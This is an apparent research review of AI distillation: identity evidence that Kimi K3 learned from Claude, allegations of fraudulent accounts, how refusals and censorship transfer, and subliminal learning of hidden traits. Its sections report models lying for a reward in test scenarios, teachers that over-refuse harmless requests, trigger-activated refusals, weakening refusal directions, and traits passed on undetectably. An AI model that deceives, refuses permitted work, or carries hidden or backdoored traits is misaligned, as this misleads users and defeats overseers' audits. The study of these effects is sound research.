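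Users' reports are harder to interpret than a test with an empty system prompt. China-US Focus's *The Identity Crisis* (2026) explains that Moonshot's interface is compatible with Anthropic's, so a user can connect a tool built for Claude to Kimi by changing one setting. If that tool's system prompt identifies the model as Claude, Kimi may simply repeat that name.

Some answers that seem to come from Kimi may come from Claude, in which case the name Claude would be correct. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's. 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that this practice differs from distillation, because another company's model answers the request and the developer's own model need not learn anything. According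 to Anthropic, Moonshot did both, and saved some of the forwarded conversations for training.

### Ryan Greenblatt's probes of Kimi K3

The system-prompt study summarises more detailed tests of K3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ran in July 2026. Greenblatt wrote the start of K3's reply and let the model continue it, a technique called prefilling. K3 produced dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which developers use to request a particular version of Claude. For comparison, Greenblatt sampled 48 answers each from a Qwen model and a GPT model. Neither claimed to be Claude, so the true rate of such claims is unlikely to be above about 6% for either model.

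The comparison shows that the questions did not lead every model to call itself Claude. But most of K3's claims to be Claude came from a single phrasing of the question, so the overall rate depends heavily on how often a tester uses that phrasing. The choice of comparison models also matters, and two are too few to establish how often models with no training on Claude's outputs would give its name.

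The dated identifiers look like stronger evidence than the name, because a model is less likely to guess them. The system-prompt study reports that real Claude models never use them to describe themselves. However, in *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity* (2026), a user reports that Claude identified itself as "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" on Anthropic's website. When the user asked about Opus, Claude also gave the identifier that K3 later produced. The website's system prompt may have contained these identifiers.

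That post weakens the argument in two ways. Claude's answers in conversation sometimes include identifiers, so a student could learn them from those answers. The identifiers also appear on public web pages, including that post, so a model could learn them without distillation. If Claude's answers never included them, a model's use of them would be poor evidence that it was trained on those answers. The model could still have learned them from saved records of requests to Anthropic's service, which label each reply with the model that wrote it, or from public code and documentation.

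Greenblatt also found signs of OpenAI's influence. K3's hidden reasoning resembled that of OpenAI's reasoning models more than Claude's, though K3 described its values in Claude-like terms. In reasoning about a developer K3 should avoid claiming as its own, OpenAI appeared three times as often as Anthropic.

This suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 to deny being ChatGPT, a common correction after earlier models' embarrassing mistakes. Such training can make a model say "Claude" more often even if it learned nothing from Claude's outputs. In an invented example, a model answers "ChatGPT" 70% of the time, "Claude" 12% and its own name 18%. If training removes "ChatGPT" and leaves the other two in the same proportion, the model will answer "Claude" 40% of the time and its own name 60%, which happens to match K3's ten answers on 17 July. The answer "Claude" is therefore weaker evidence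 of distillation from Claude when a model has been trained to reject "ChatGPT". The absence of "ChatGPT" is equally weak evidence that OpenAI's models had no influence.

### Name, style and conduct

The system-prompt study then tested whether a model that used Claude's name also wrote and behaved like Claude. It compared GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and older versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

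Most models accepted almost any name they were assigned. In 29 of 38 pairings of a model with a false name, the model adopted the name at least 90% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 agreed that it was Kimi in all ten answers. Accepting an assigned name is therefore not a sign of distillation. K3 had sometimes called itself Claude without being told to, but it accepted that name in only five of ten answers when the prompt assigned it.

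The researchers tested conduct with five situations that offered a reward for lying. In one, a hiring manager asks whether the model has finished summarising a 50-page document and promises to hire only candidates who say yes. GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The table compares the rate of deceptive answers with three features of style.

| Share of answers | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | GLM 5.2: no name, then "Claude" | Kimi K3: no name, then "Claude" |
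|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a phrase like "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 12%, then 42% | 11%, then 11% |
| Use "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 28%, then 69% | 56%, then 48% |
| Use an em dash | 0% | 92% | 54%, then 93% | 95%, then 92% |
| Are deceptive | near 0% | near 0% | 69%, then 22% | 1%, then 1% |

K3 had used Claude's name but rarely used Claude's most distinctive phrase, and its punctuation was close to GPT-5.2's. Its honesty matched Claude's and GPT-5.2's equally well. On personality questionnaires, K3 was statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet on seven of eight traits, and GLM was almost as close. These similarities may come from what developers generally want in an assistant, so they are weak evidence of which model was trained on another's outputs.

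GLM had given its own name in every answer. When told it was Claude, it used some of Claude's phrases but also more em dashes, which Sonnet never used in these tests. The large fall in GLM's deception rate had little to do with the name Claude. Adding only the date to the system prompt reduced the rate from 69% to 43%, and telling GLM that it was any assistant, including ChatGPT or GLM itself, reduced it to between 20% and 40%. When Llama and Gemma were told they were Claude, Llama's rate rose from 74% to 87% and Gemma's from 87% to 97%. The researchers suggest that these two models may have taken the line about identity as a cue to play along.

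GLM's share of uncensored answers on sensitive Chinese topics rose from 17% to 85% under Claude's name. This effect was not specific to Claude either, since describing a Western developer had a similar effect. When the developer was described as based in Beijing, the share was 27%. There was no useful comparison with K3, because Moonshot's interface blocked 40 of the 48 requests before they reached the model.

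A model's name, style and conduct can therefore change separately. The researchers think any Claude text in K3's training blended into a single default character, which would explain why assigning the name had no further effect. K3 could also have learned the name from the web without training on many of Claude's answers. The style results do not show which explanation is right, partly because the researchers chose the phrases by hand and compared K3 with Sonnet, whereas Anthropic alleges that Moonshot mainly used Opus.

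### Evidence from accounts

A company that sells access to a model can look for distillation in its own records, without asking a suspected student model its name. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and Claude's reply.

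Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment methods and data attached to the requests. It says this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek. MiniMax's requests matched its public product plans. MiniMax also redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

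The September report added much larger figures and four more companies.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Forwarded customers' requests and collected Claude's reasoning |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did the same with selected users of coding tools |
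| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Collected Claude's reasoning and used Claude to clean it |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |

It also alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reseller of American models through a shell company to collect its customers' conversations.

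Claude normally returns a reference to its full reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, started new conversations and prompted Claude to turn them back into the full text. Someone who does this probably wants training data, because an ordinary customer has little use for the reasoning behind an answer they already have.

These allegations fit poorly with the names the models give. Anthropic claims that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Yet the large Qwen 3.5 model called itself Claude in only 0.6% of its answers before researchers fine-tuned it in the experiment on whether style alone can pass on a name. If the allegation is correct, a model can learn from many of Claude's answers and still almost never call itself Claude. Alibaba could have filtered out the name or trained Qwen on its own identity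 afterward.

Account records can show that a company collected Claude's answers, but not which released model it trained on them or how much they improved it. Resellers make it harder to tell even which company collected the answers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Sputnik's *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026, US law enforcement and intelligence agencies also accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation. The agencies claimed that the companies had evaded restrictions in order to collect outputs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX models, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge.

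### Replies and criticism

The accused companies have said little. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. 林 reports that in September Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not answer an enquiry made outside office hours. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond either. Companies often refuse to discuss accusations, whether true or false, so their silence is weak evidence.

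In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, and US officials alleged that the company had distilled several models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. The most specific reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Xian said Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days.

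The dates make it implausible that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers. But they don't rule out fine-tuning an existing base model on some of them, which can take far less time, and they have no bearing on whether Moonshot used older Claude models. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot as using mostly Opus, so it offers little support for the officials' claim about Fable. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless thought that distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, had contributed to K3. But Mowshowitz considered it far from the whole explanation and noted that K3's practical performance might be about what one would expect from a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

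Several AI experts also said that the White House had not justified its accusation. That criticism was stronger in July than after Anthropic's September report, which gave dates, numbers of accounts and methods. Outsiders still cannot check the underlying records, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It competes with these companies, and its February post used the allegations to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The experts also argued that distillation is not theft of intellectual property because nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. This objection would apply even if Moonshot had distilled Claude.

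Chinese officials rejected the American agencies' statement. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China's progress in AI came from self-reliance and open cooperation, and urged the United States to stop making false accusations, according to Sputnik. The Commerce Ministry called the charges baseless and accused Washington of trying to monopolise the industry, according to 林.

China's internet regulator began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot after Anthropic's report, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The regulator is concerned that the companies may have exposed sensitive Chinese data by sending it to Claude. The investigation shows that officials took seriously the allegation that the companies forwarded requests to Claude, but it does not confirm that either company trained on the replies.

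### How much each kind of evidence should count

The table ranks the evidence someone might have that a developer distilled Claude, from strongest to weakest. It then lists evidence that would lower confidence in that conclusion or make a false name less informative.

| Evidence | Effect on confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer admits it, or its training records contain answers it collected from Claude | Very large rise | This is direct evidence, though the amount and effect may remain unknown |
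| An independent investigator confirms account records that lead to the developer | Large rise | Collecting millions of answers has few other likely purposes |
| Only the accuser has seen the account records | Moderate to large rise | The records are specific, but the accuser may be mistaken or biased |
| The model finds Claude's wording more probable than a suitable reference model does | Moderate rise | This tests the model's text predictions and does not depend on its name |
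| A downloaded copy says "Claude" in many languages and phrasings, with no system prompt | Small to moderate rise | The name comes from training, but perhaps from web text |
| The model gives dated Claude identifiers | Small rise | They are hard to guess but appear on public pages |
| A screenshot shows the model saying "Claude" once | Almost none | A system prompt, a leading question or chance could explain it |
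| The model gives its own name | Almost no fall | A developer can easily correct the name |
| The developer trained the model to deny being ChatGPT | "Claude" counts for less | Removing the most common wrong name makes the others more frequent |
| The model says "Claude" in only one language, or gives many different wrong names | "Claude" counts for much less | The model may be guessing from context |
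| The service forwarded the request to Claude | "Claude" counts for nothing | The name is correct, and the suspected student did not write the answer |

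## How refusals, warnings and censorship pass to a student

A student of a cautious teacher can copy the wording of its refusals, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot", and can learn which requests to refuse. It can also acquire a general leaning towards caution or compliance, which affects its decisions even when nobody has asked for anything forbidden. A student can pick up one of these without the others. For example, it may refuse the same requests as its teacher in different words, or weigh risks more carefully without refusing more requests.

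### Refusals in early ChatGPT data

Student models trained on ChatGPT's conversations in 2023 learned to refuse requests because the conversations included its refusals as well as its useful answers. To prevent this, some developers deleted the refusals before training. Eric Hartford, for example, removed refusals and moralising answers from the ChatGPT-written dataset behind a model called WizardLM, then trained an "uncensored" version on the rest.

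Searching for stock phrases is a simple way to find refusals, but it flags some helpful answers and misses some refusals. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 phrases for counting refusals, including "As an AI", "I cannot" and "illegal". A developer who used that list as a filter would delete a helpful answer explaining that a landlord's conduct is illegal, but would keep the refusal "That isn't something I'll help with."

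Even a perfect filter would remove only the refusals themselves. The teacher's general leaning could still affect its other answers.

### A leaning that passes through science answers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether such a leaning can pass to a student through correct answers to ordinary questions. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios, but with opposite endings. In one scenario, a planned change carries a two percent chance of injury. The harm-avoiding version learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, while the harm-accepting version learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed.

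In ManagerBench, a model working for an organisation must choose between achieving its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original Qwen model avoided the harm in 50.6% of cases, the harm-avoiding version in 56.3% and the harm-accepting version in 24.9%. Neither version changed significantly on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, which test whether a model complies with harmful requests. The teachers therefore differed in how they weighed risks but not noticeably in what they refused.

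The teachers then answered 16,364 questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, showing their working. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every teacher had answered correctly at least once, and used one correct answer per question from each teacher. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. Tang and Yen trained three smaller models on it, none of which shared the teacher's base model. The table shows how often each student avoided harm on ManagerBench.

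| Student | Before distillation | After the original Qwen teacher | After the harm-accepting teacher | After the harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |

The choice of teacher made a difference of 15 to 28 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the training twice more for Qwen2.5 and Granite, the gap was always at least 16 points. In one test case, a delivery company could halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students listed similar benefits and risks, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, partly because other companies had done so, while the student of the harm-avoiding teacher kept the safe ones.

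The harm-accepting teacher did not clearly make its students more reckless than before. Two avoided harm slightly more often, and the third's decline was not statistically significant. Science answers from the original Qwen model had made all three students more cautious, and the harm-accepting teacher's answers removed at least half of that gain. The harm-avoiding teacher's students also became more reluctant to pursue their goals when only property was at stake. Granite pursued its goal in 94.7% of these cases before distillation and 81.7% afterward.

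Tang and Yen compared the two teachers' predictions at every position in the answers to find out what passed the leaning to the students. At about 2% of positions, the teacher that had written the answer predicted the next token correctly and the other teacher predicted a different one. These divergence tokens were often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of the loss reduced the gap between Granite's two students from 23.5 points to 9.5, and between Qwen2.5's from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens did not reduce the gap significantly. The gap also remained when another model paraphrased all the answers before training.

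Later safety training did not remove the difference either. Preference training made the students avoid harm more often, but Granite avoided it in only 65.5% of cases after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, compared with 72.5% after learning from the original one. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data backfired, and the students then avoided harm in less than 8% of cases and complied with at least 60% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

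The effect depended on the teacher. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with two versions of a Mistral model, the gaps were 13.6 points for Qwen2.5, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. They had trained the teachers to differ, so the results show that a leaning can pass to a student through correct science answers, but not how much this happens with the teachers developers normally use. The students showed no consistent difference on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, which is unsurprising because their teachers had not differed on those benchmarks.

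### Teachers with weakened refusals

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, changed the teachers' refusals directly. They compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts and took the average difference, a list of numbers $v$ that acts as a "refusal direction". While the teacher wrote, they changed its internal state $h$ to

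$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v,$$

where a negative $\alpha$ makes refusals less likely. The altered teachers answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained fresh copies of the same models on the answers.

At the strongest setting, the Qwen 2.5 student complied with 60 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 6 for a student of the unaltered teacher. The figures for Llama 2 were 33 and 2. The researchers express this as the share of the teacher's change that reached the student, which for Qwen was

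$$\frac{60-6}{92-4}\approx 0.61,$$

since the teacher itself had gone from 4 to 92. Llama resisted for longer. When its teacher complied with 45 requests, the student complied with only 5, and the student changed sharply only once the teacher complied with almost everything. These students started from the same model as their teachers, which makes hidden traits easier to pass on, so a student with a different base model might change less.

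### Refusals tied to a trigger

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Gemma teacher models to give a fixed refusal when the prompt contained a trigger and to answer normally otherwise. The triggers were a made-up word, two numbers and a combination of common words ("name", "difference" and "many"). When the trigger was present, the teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of the time.

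The researchers trained students no larger than the teacher on either 3,000 of its number sequences or its answers to 3,000 ordinary questions. In each case, one group saw only the text and another learned to match the teacher's probabilities. The table shows how often the students refused prompts containing a trigger. Before distillation, they refused 2.19% of these prompts.

| What the student learned from | Number sequences | Answers to questions | Average |
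|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (sequence distillation) | 2.12% | 1.31% | 1.72% |
| Probabilities (logit distillation) | 9.91% | 31.03% | 20.47% |

The sampled text did not pass on the refusal at all, though ordinary answers from teachers trained on a set of graduate-level science questions raised their students' scores on such questions by an average of 4.8 points. The probabilities passed on much more. With the trigger made of common words, one Gemma student refused 85.5% of the time, although none of its training examples showed the triggered refusal. Most of these results come from a single training run, but the difference between text and probabilities appears in both model families.

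The students that learned to refuse did not copy the teacher's wording. A search for the teacher's exact sentence found no matches in any student's answers, even though the Gemma student refused 85.5% of the time. That search alone would have missed the transfer.

### How both results can hold

Tang and Yen's students acquired a leaning from sampled text, while Mansurov and colleagues' students did not acquire a triggered refusal from it. The two results are compatible because a student can learn a trait from sampled text only if the trait changes that text. Let $q_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q_T(y\mid x)$ the probability after someone has altered it to make the teacher. On average, $n$ sampled answers to the prompt provide

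$$n\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_T(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

of evidence that the altered teacher wrote them, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. If the alteration affects only prompts with the trigger, the two distributions are nearly the same for all other prompts, and this quantity stays close to zero. A general leaning changes small choices throughout the teacher's writing. If 2% of the tokens differ, a 500-token answer contains about ten of them, and thousands of answers contain tens of thousands.

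Logit distillation can expose a student to changes in the teacher's probabilities that are too small to appear in sampled answers. Suppose the word "many", one part of a trigger, raises the probability that the teacher begins with "I'm sorry" from 0.001% to 0.05%. If the word appeared in all 3,000 prompts, only one or two of the sampled answers would begin that way, but a student trained on the teacher's probabilities would be trained on the increase 3,000 times. This may be why the trigger made of common words passed on so well through the answers to ordinary questions.

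The two experiments also differ in model size, training text length and fine-tuning method, so they do not establish that the trigger is the cause. But König and colleagues' result supports that explanation, since they weakened refusal throughout the teacher's writing and harmless text was enough to pass the change on.

### A teacher that refused almost everything

Adding the refusal direction instead of subtracting it makes a model refuse far too much. Li and colleagues built the teachers for SafeSteer this way. One refused to explain who Larry Page is, and another warned that cleaning a showerhead could be harmful. According to an automatic judge, the four teachers refused between 96.5% and 100% of 805 harmless requests. Their students refused only 1.2% to 4.0%, close to the original models' 1.4% to 2.2%.

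The students avoided over-refusing because they never trained on the teacher's answers to harmless requests. Each student wrote its own answers to 100 harmful requests, and training used the teacher's probabilities to adjust how it answered. The loss covered only 50 tokens associated with refusing, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". The students became somewhat better at refusing harmful requests. Across seven tests, Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of complying with them fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, though Llama-3-8B's fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%.

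The choice of prompts can therefore determine which of a teacher's refusals a student learns. But these students started as assistants that could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a base model might not have made that distinction. Distillation can also make a student refuse harmless requests. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that a model distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32.00% of harmless questions about morality, compared with 0.52% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

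### DeepSeek-R1's political censorship

Refusals can also follow one government's or company's policy. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts on topics sensitive in China that DeepSeek-R1 censored but three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 refused outright in 2.7% of these cases and gave a stock answer praising China or stating the government's position in the other 97.3%. It skipped its usual reasoning in both kinds of answer.

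The six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the same prompts, or about 15 to 30 each. Most of these prompts were about the Tiananmen Square massacre. One student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its reasoning before refusing to answer, which suggests that its training data included a few such responses from R1.

The official models distilled from R1 kept only a trace of its censorship, although *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) cites this research as showing that the censorship "transfers to models distilled from it". Little of the censorship may have passed on because the training data consisted largely of reasoning traces, while R1's censored answers contained no reasoning. A developer who selected answers for their reasoning would have discarded most of the censored ones without trying to.

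Naseh and colleagues showed that censorship can transfer if the training data contains it. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, then tested it on 200 other questions about Taiwan.

| Censored examples added | Kind of example | Share of Taiwan questions censored |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | R1's answers, chosen at random | 82.0% |
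| 10 | R1's answers, chosen to cover different subtopics | 84.5% |
| 10 | The same refusal sentence every time | 98.5% |
| 30 | R1's answers, chosen at random | 95.5% |

Ten examples, about 1% of the data, were enough to make the student censor most questions on the topic. Repeating the same sentence worked best, perhaps because a fixed response is easier to memorise. Performance on mathematics and science changed little. With 30 censored examples, the score on one mathematics test fell from 84.6% to 81.2%, while the scores on two other tests rose slightly.

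As the researchers added more examples about Taiwan, the student also censored more questions on other topics sensitive in China, and it more often answered unrelated science questions without reasoning first. If a developer trains a model on R1's answers without checking them, a few censored answers could therefore affect how the model responds on other topics. Besides training data, the system prompt can affect how much a student censors. GLM 5.2 answered restricted questions much more openly when its system prompt named it Claude.

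### Whether distilled models lose their teacher's safeguards

In February 2026, Anthropic warned that models distilled without permission "lack necessary safeguards". The claim is partly true by definition, because a student cannot inherit filters that a company runs outside the model. Whether it inherits the teacher's refusals depends on whether the training data contains any, and a rival that collects only Claude's answers to programming questions will get few refusals.

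Training on a teacher's outputs can leave a student less safe than the teacher. *DART* (2026), which trained a model to judge when differences between demographic groups matter, found that the student learned the teacher's reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a student trained on a medical model's answers gave unsafe responses to 43 of 50 harmful prompts. The teacher did so for 33, so it had few safeguards to pass on. The comparison with the student's original model, which did so for 23, is more informative because it suggests that the student lost some of the caution it already had.

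*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more likely to comply with harmful requests. The prompt template, the fixed text placed around each training example, could make the problem worse.

But distillation can also strengthen a student's refusals, even when the same data weakens another's. In Tang and Yen's experiment, training on science answers from the original Qwen teacher raised Qwen2.5's compliance with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench from 34.1% to 48.9%. Training on the same answers lowered Ministral's compliance from 68.0% to 57.7% and Granite's from 32.7% to 24.6%.

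Developers can also add safety training afterward, even with examples from a different teacher. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model improved by 25.3% on safety after training on data from Qwen3-8B. But its reasoning got noticeably worse, so a developer that distilled a rival's model for its reasoning ability has a reason to skip this step.

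## Traits passed on by data that never mentions them

A teacher model with a preference for owls can pass it on to a student model through lists of numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls. The teacher then continues short lists of numbers, and a filter discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on the remaining lists without the system prompt. Afterwards, it names owls as its favourite animal more often than a control student whose teacher had no such instruction.

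The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the student of a teacher that preferred cats chose cats in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% for the original Qwen model and 2.9% for the control student. The trait is hard to detect in the training data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number lists from control lists. Given one list of each kind, it identified the teacher's about 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

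The student must share its teacher's base model, as Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, note.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Let the student's parameters be $\theta$ and the teacher's be $\theta+d$, where $d$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For a given input, the student produces a list of output scores $f(\theta)$. The Jacobian $J$ is a table of how fast each output changes as each parameter increases, with one row per output and one column per parameter. Because $d$ is small, the teacher's outputs are about $f(\theta)+Jd$.

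If the student trains to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, one gradient step of size $\eta$ moves its parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta J^\top\big(f(\theta+d)-f(\theta)\big)\approx\eta J^\top J d .$$

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

$$d\cdot\Delta\theta\approx\eta\, d^\top J^\top J d=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0 .$$

On any input, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless $Jd$ is zero, in which case it does not move. Suppose the teacher got its trait from one small step of size $\varepsilon$ down the gradient $g$ of some loss, such as one that penalizes not naming owls, so that $d=-\varepsilon g$. The student's step then changes that loss by $g\cdot\Delta\theta\approx-(\eta/\varepsilon)\lVert Jd\rVert^2$, which is never positive. The same result holds on average for a language model trained on sampled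 text, with $\lVert Jd\rVert^2$ replaced by the variance of the entries of $Jd$ under the model's own probabilities.

A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. Its visible output is $ab$, and its hidden trait is the value of $a$. The original model has $a=1$ and $b=2$, so its output is 2. Raising $a$ to 1.1 produces the teacher, whose output is 2.2. Two students, each starting with an output of 2, take one step of size 0.1 towards 2.2.

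| Student | Starting values $(a,b)$ | $J$ | Step | Trait afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the teacher's start | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (+0.04, +0.02) | 1.04 |
| Starts elsewhere | (−1, −2) | (−2, −1) | (−0.04, −0.02) | −1.04 |

Both students move closer to the teacher's visible output, but only the first moves closer to its trait. In general, if the two models start with the same outputs but different parameters, the inner product becomes $\eta\,(J_S d)\cdot(J_T d)$, where $J_S$ belongs to the student and $J_T$ to the teacher's original model. It can be positive or negative, but for two large networks with unrelated parameters it is usually close to zero. Most real pairs also start with different outputs, so much of what the student learns has nothing to do with the trait.

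Li and colleagues tested this on small networks that classify handwritten digits. They gave each network some extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained the teacher only to recognise digits. The student then learned to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, without seeing a digit or a label. It recognised 75.16% of real digits when it started from the same parameters as the teacher, but only 9.52%, no better than guessing, when it started from different ones.

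Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that the derivation covers only one step from a shared start. In their experiments, moving the teacher further from that start first helped the student and then harmed it. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tracked every step of the digit experiment in 100 runs. The student's gradient pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075 (1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none), but these small effects added up to 55.3% accuracy. When the researchers removed just the helpful part of each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

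### What in the numbers carries the trait

The gradient argument explains why a student moves towards its teacher, but not which features of the text move it. *It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, proposes that the trait passes through entangled tokens, whose probabilities rise together. A model represents tens of thousands of tokens in only a few thousand dimensions, so the representations of some unrelated tokens must overlap. Raising the probability of "owl" may then also raise that of "087". An owl-loving teacher would write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would become more likely to say "owl".

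In their most striking evidence, which involved no training, telling a Qwen model that it loved the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. They also tried keeping rare tokens out of the data by restricting a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to tokens it gave a probability above 5%. Transfer of the owl preference fell from 60% to about 28%, so rare tokens seem to contribute to the transfer but cannot fully explain it.

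Later tests suggest that entangled tokens are not the general cause. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) found that students still picked up the trait when trained only on tokens not entangled with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that a preference for cats passed on best when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, and so never wrote less likely ones. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026), which studied prompting alone, found that the overlap between animal and number tokens predicted answers less well in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in an 8-billion-parameter one (a correlation of 0.108 against 0.188). It found no positive correlation in two Qwen models, which split numbers into several tokens.

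Entanglement can still carry a trait under some conditions. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes an artificial setup in which the student picked up a preference for a digit when that digit's output representation overlapped with those of other numbers. When the researchers removed the overlap, the student did not pick up the preference at all.

Schrodi and colleagues proposed that a trait passes to the student through divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits make different predictions. Amjith and colleagues reported that leaving these tokens out of training removed most of the transfer, but in Tang and Yen's experiment with science answers, doing so only narrowed the gap between students. Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the text, but they don't explain how training on them gives the student the trait.

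Blank and colleagues offer such an explanation, based on a steering vector, which works like the refusal direction that König and colleagues added to their teachers' internal activity. Blank and colleagues measured the average change that "You love cats" caused in the teacher's activity while it prepared to write numbers, and the average change that training caused in the student's activity. The two changes pointed in similar directions.

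When the vector was removed from a teacher that still had its system prompt, the teacher's numbers passed on almost none of the trait. Adding the vector to a teacher without the prompt made its numbers pass the trait on. In the trained student, undoing the change along its own learned vector removed more than half of the trait. This account also predicted which preferences would transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally learned to prefer those whose vectors could make the original model name the animal (a correlation of 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no such effect, and students did not learn those preferences.

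The steering vector also helps extend the gradient argument to system prompts. A system prompt leaves the teacher's parameters unchanged, so $d$ would be zero. But adding a constant vector to a layer's activity is equivalent to changing a set of constants in the model, and the argument can apply to those constants.

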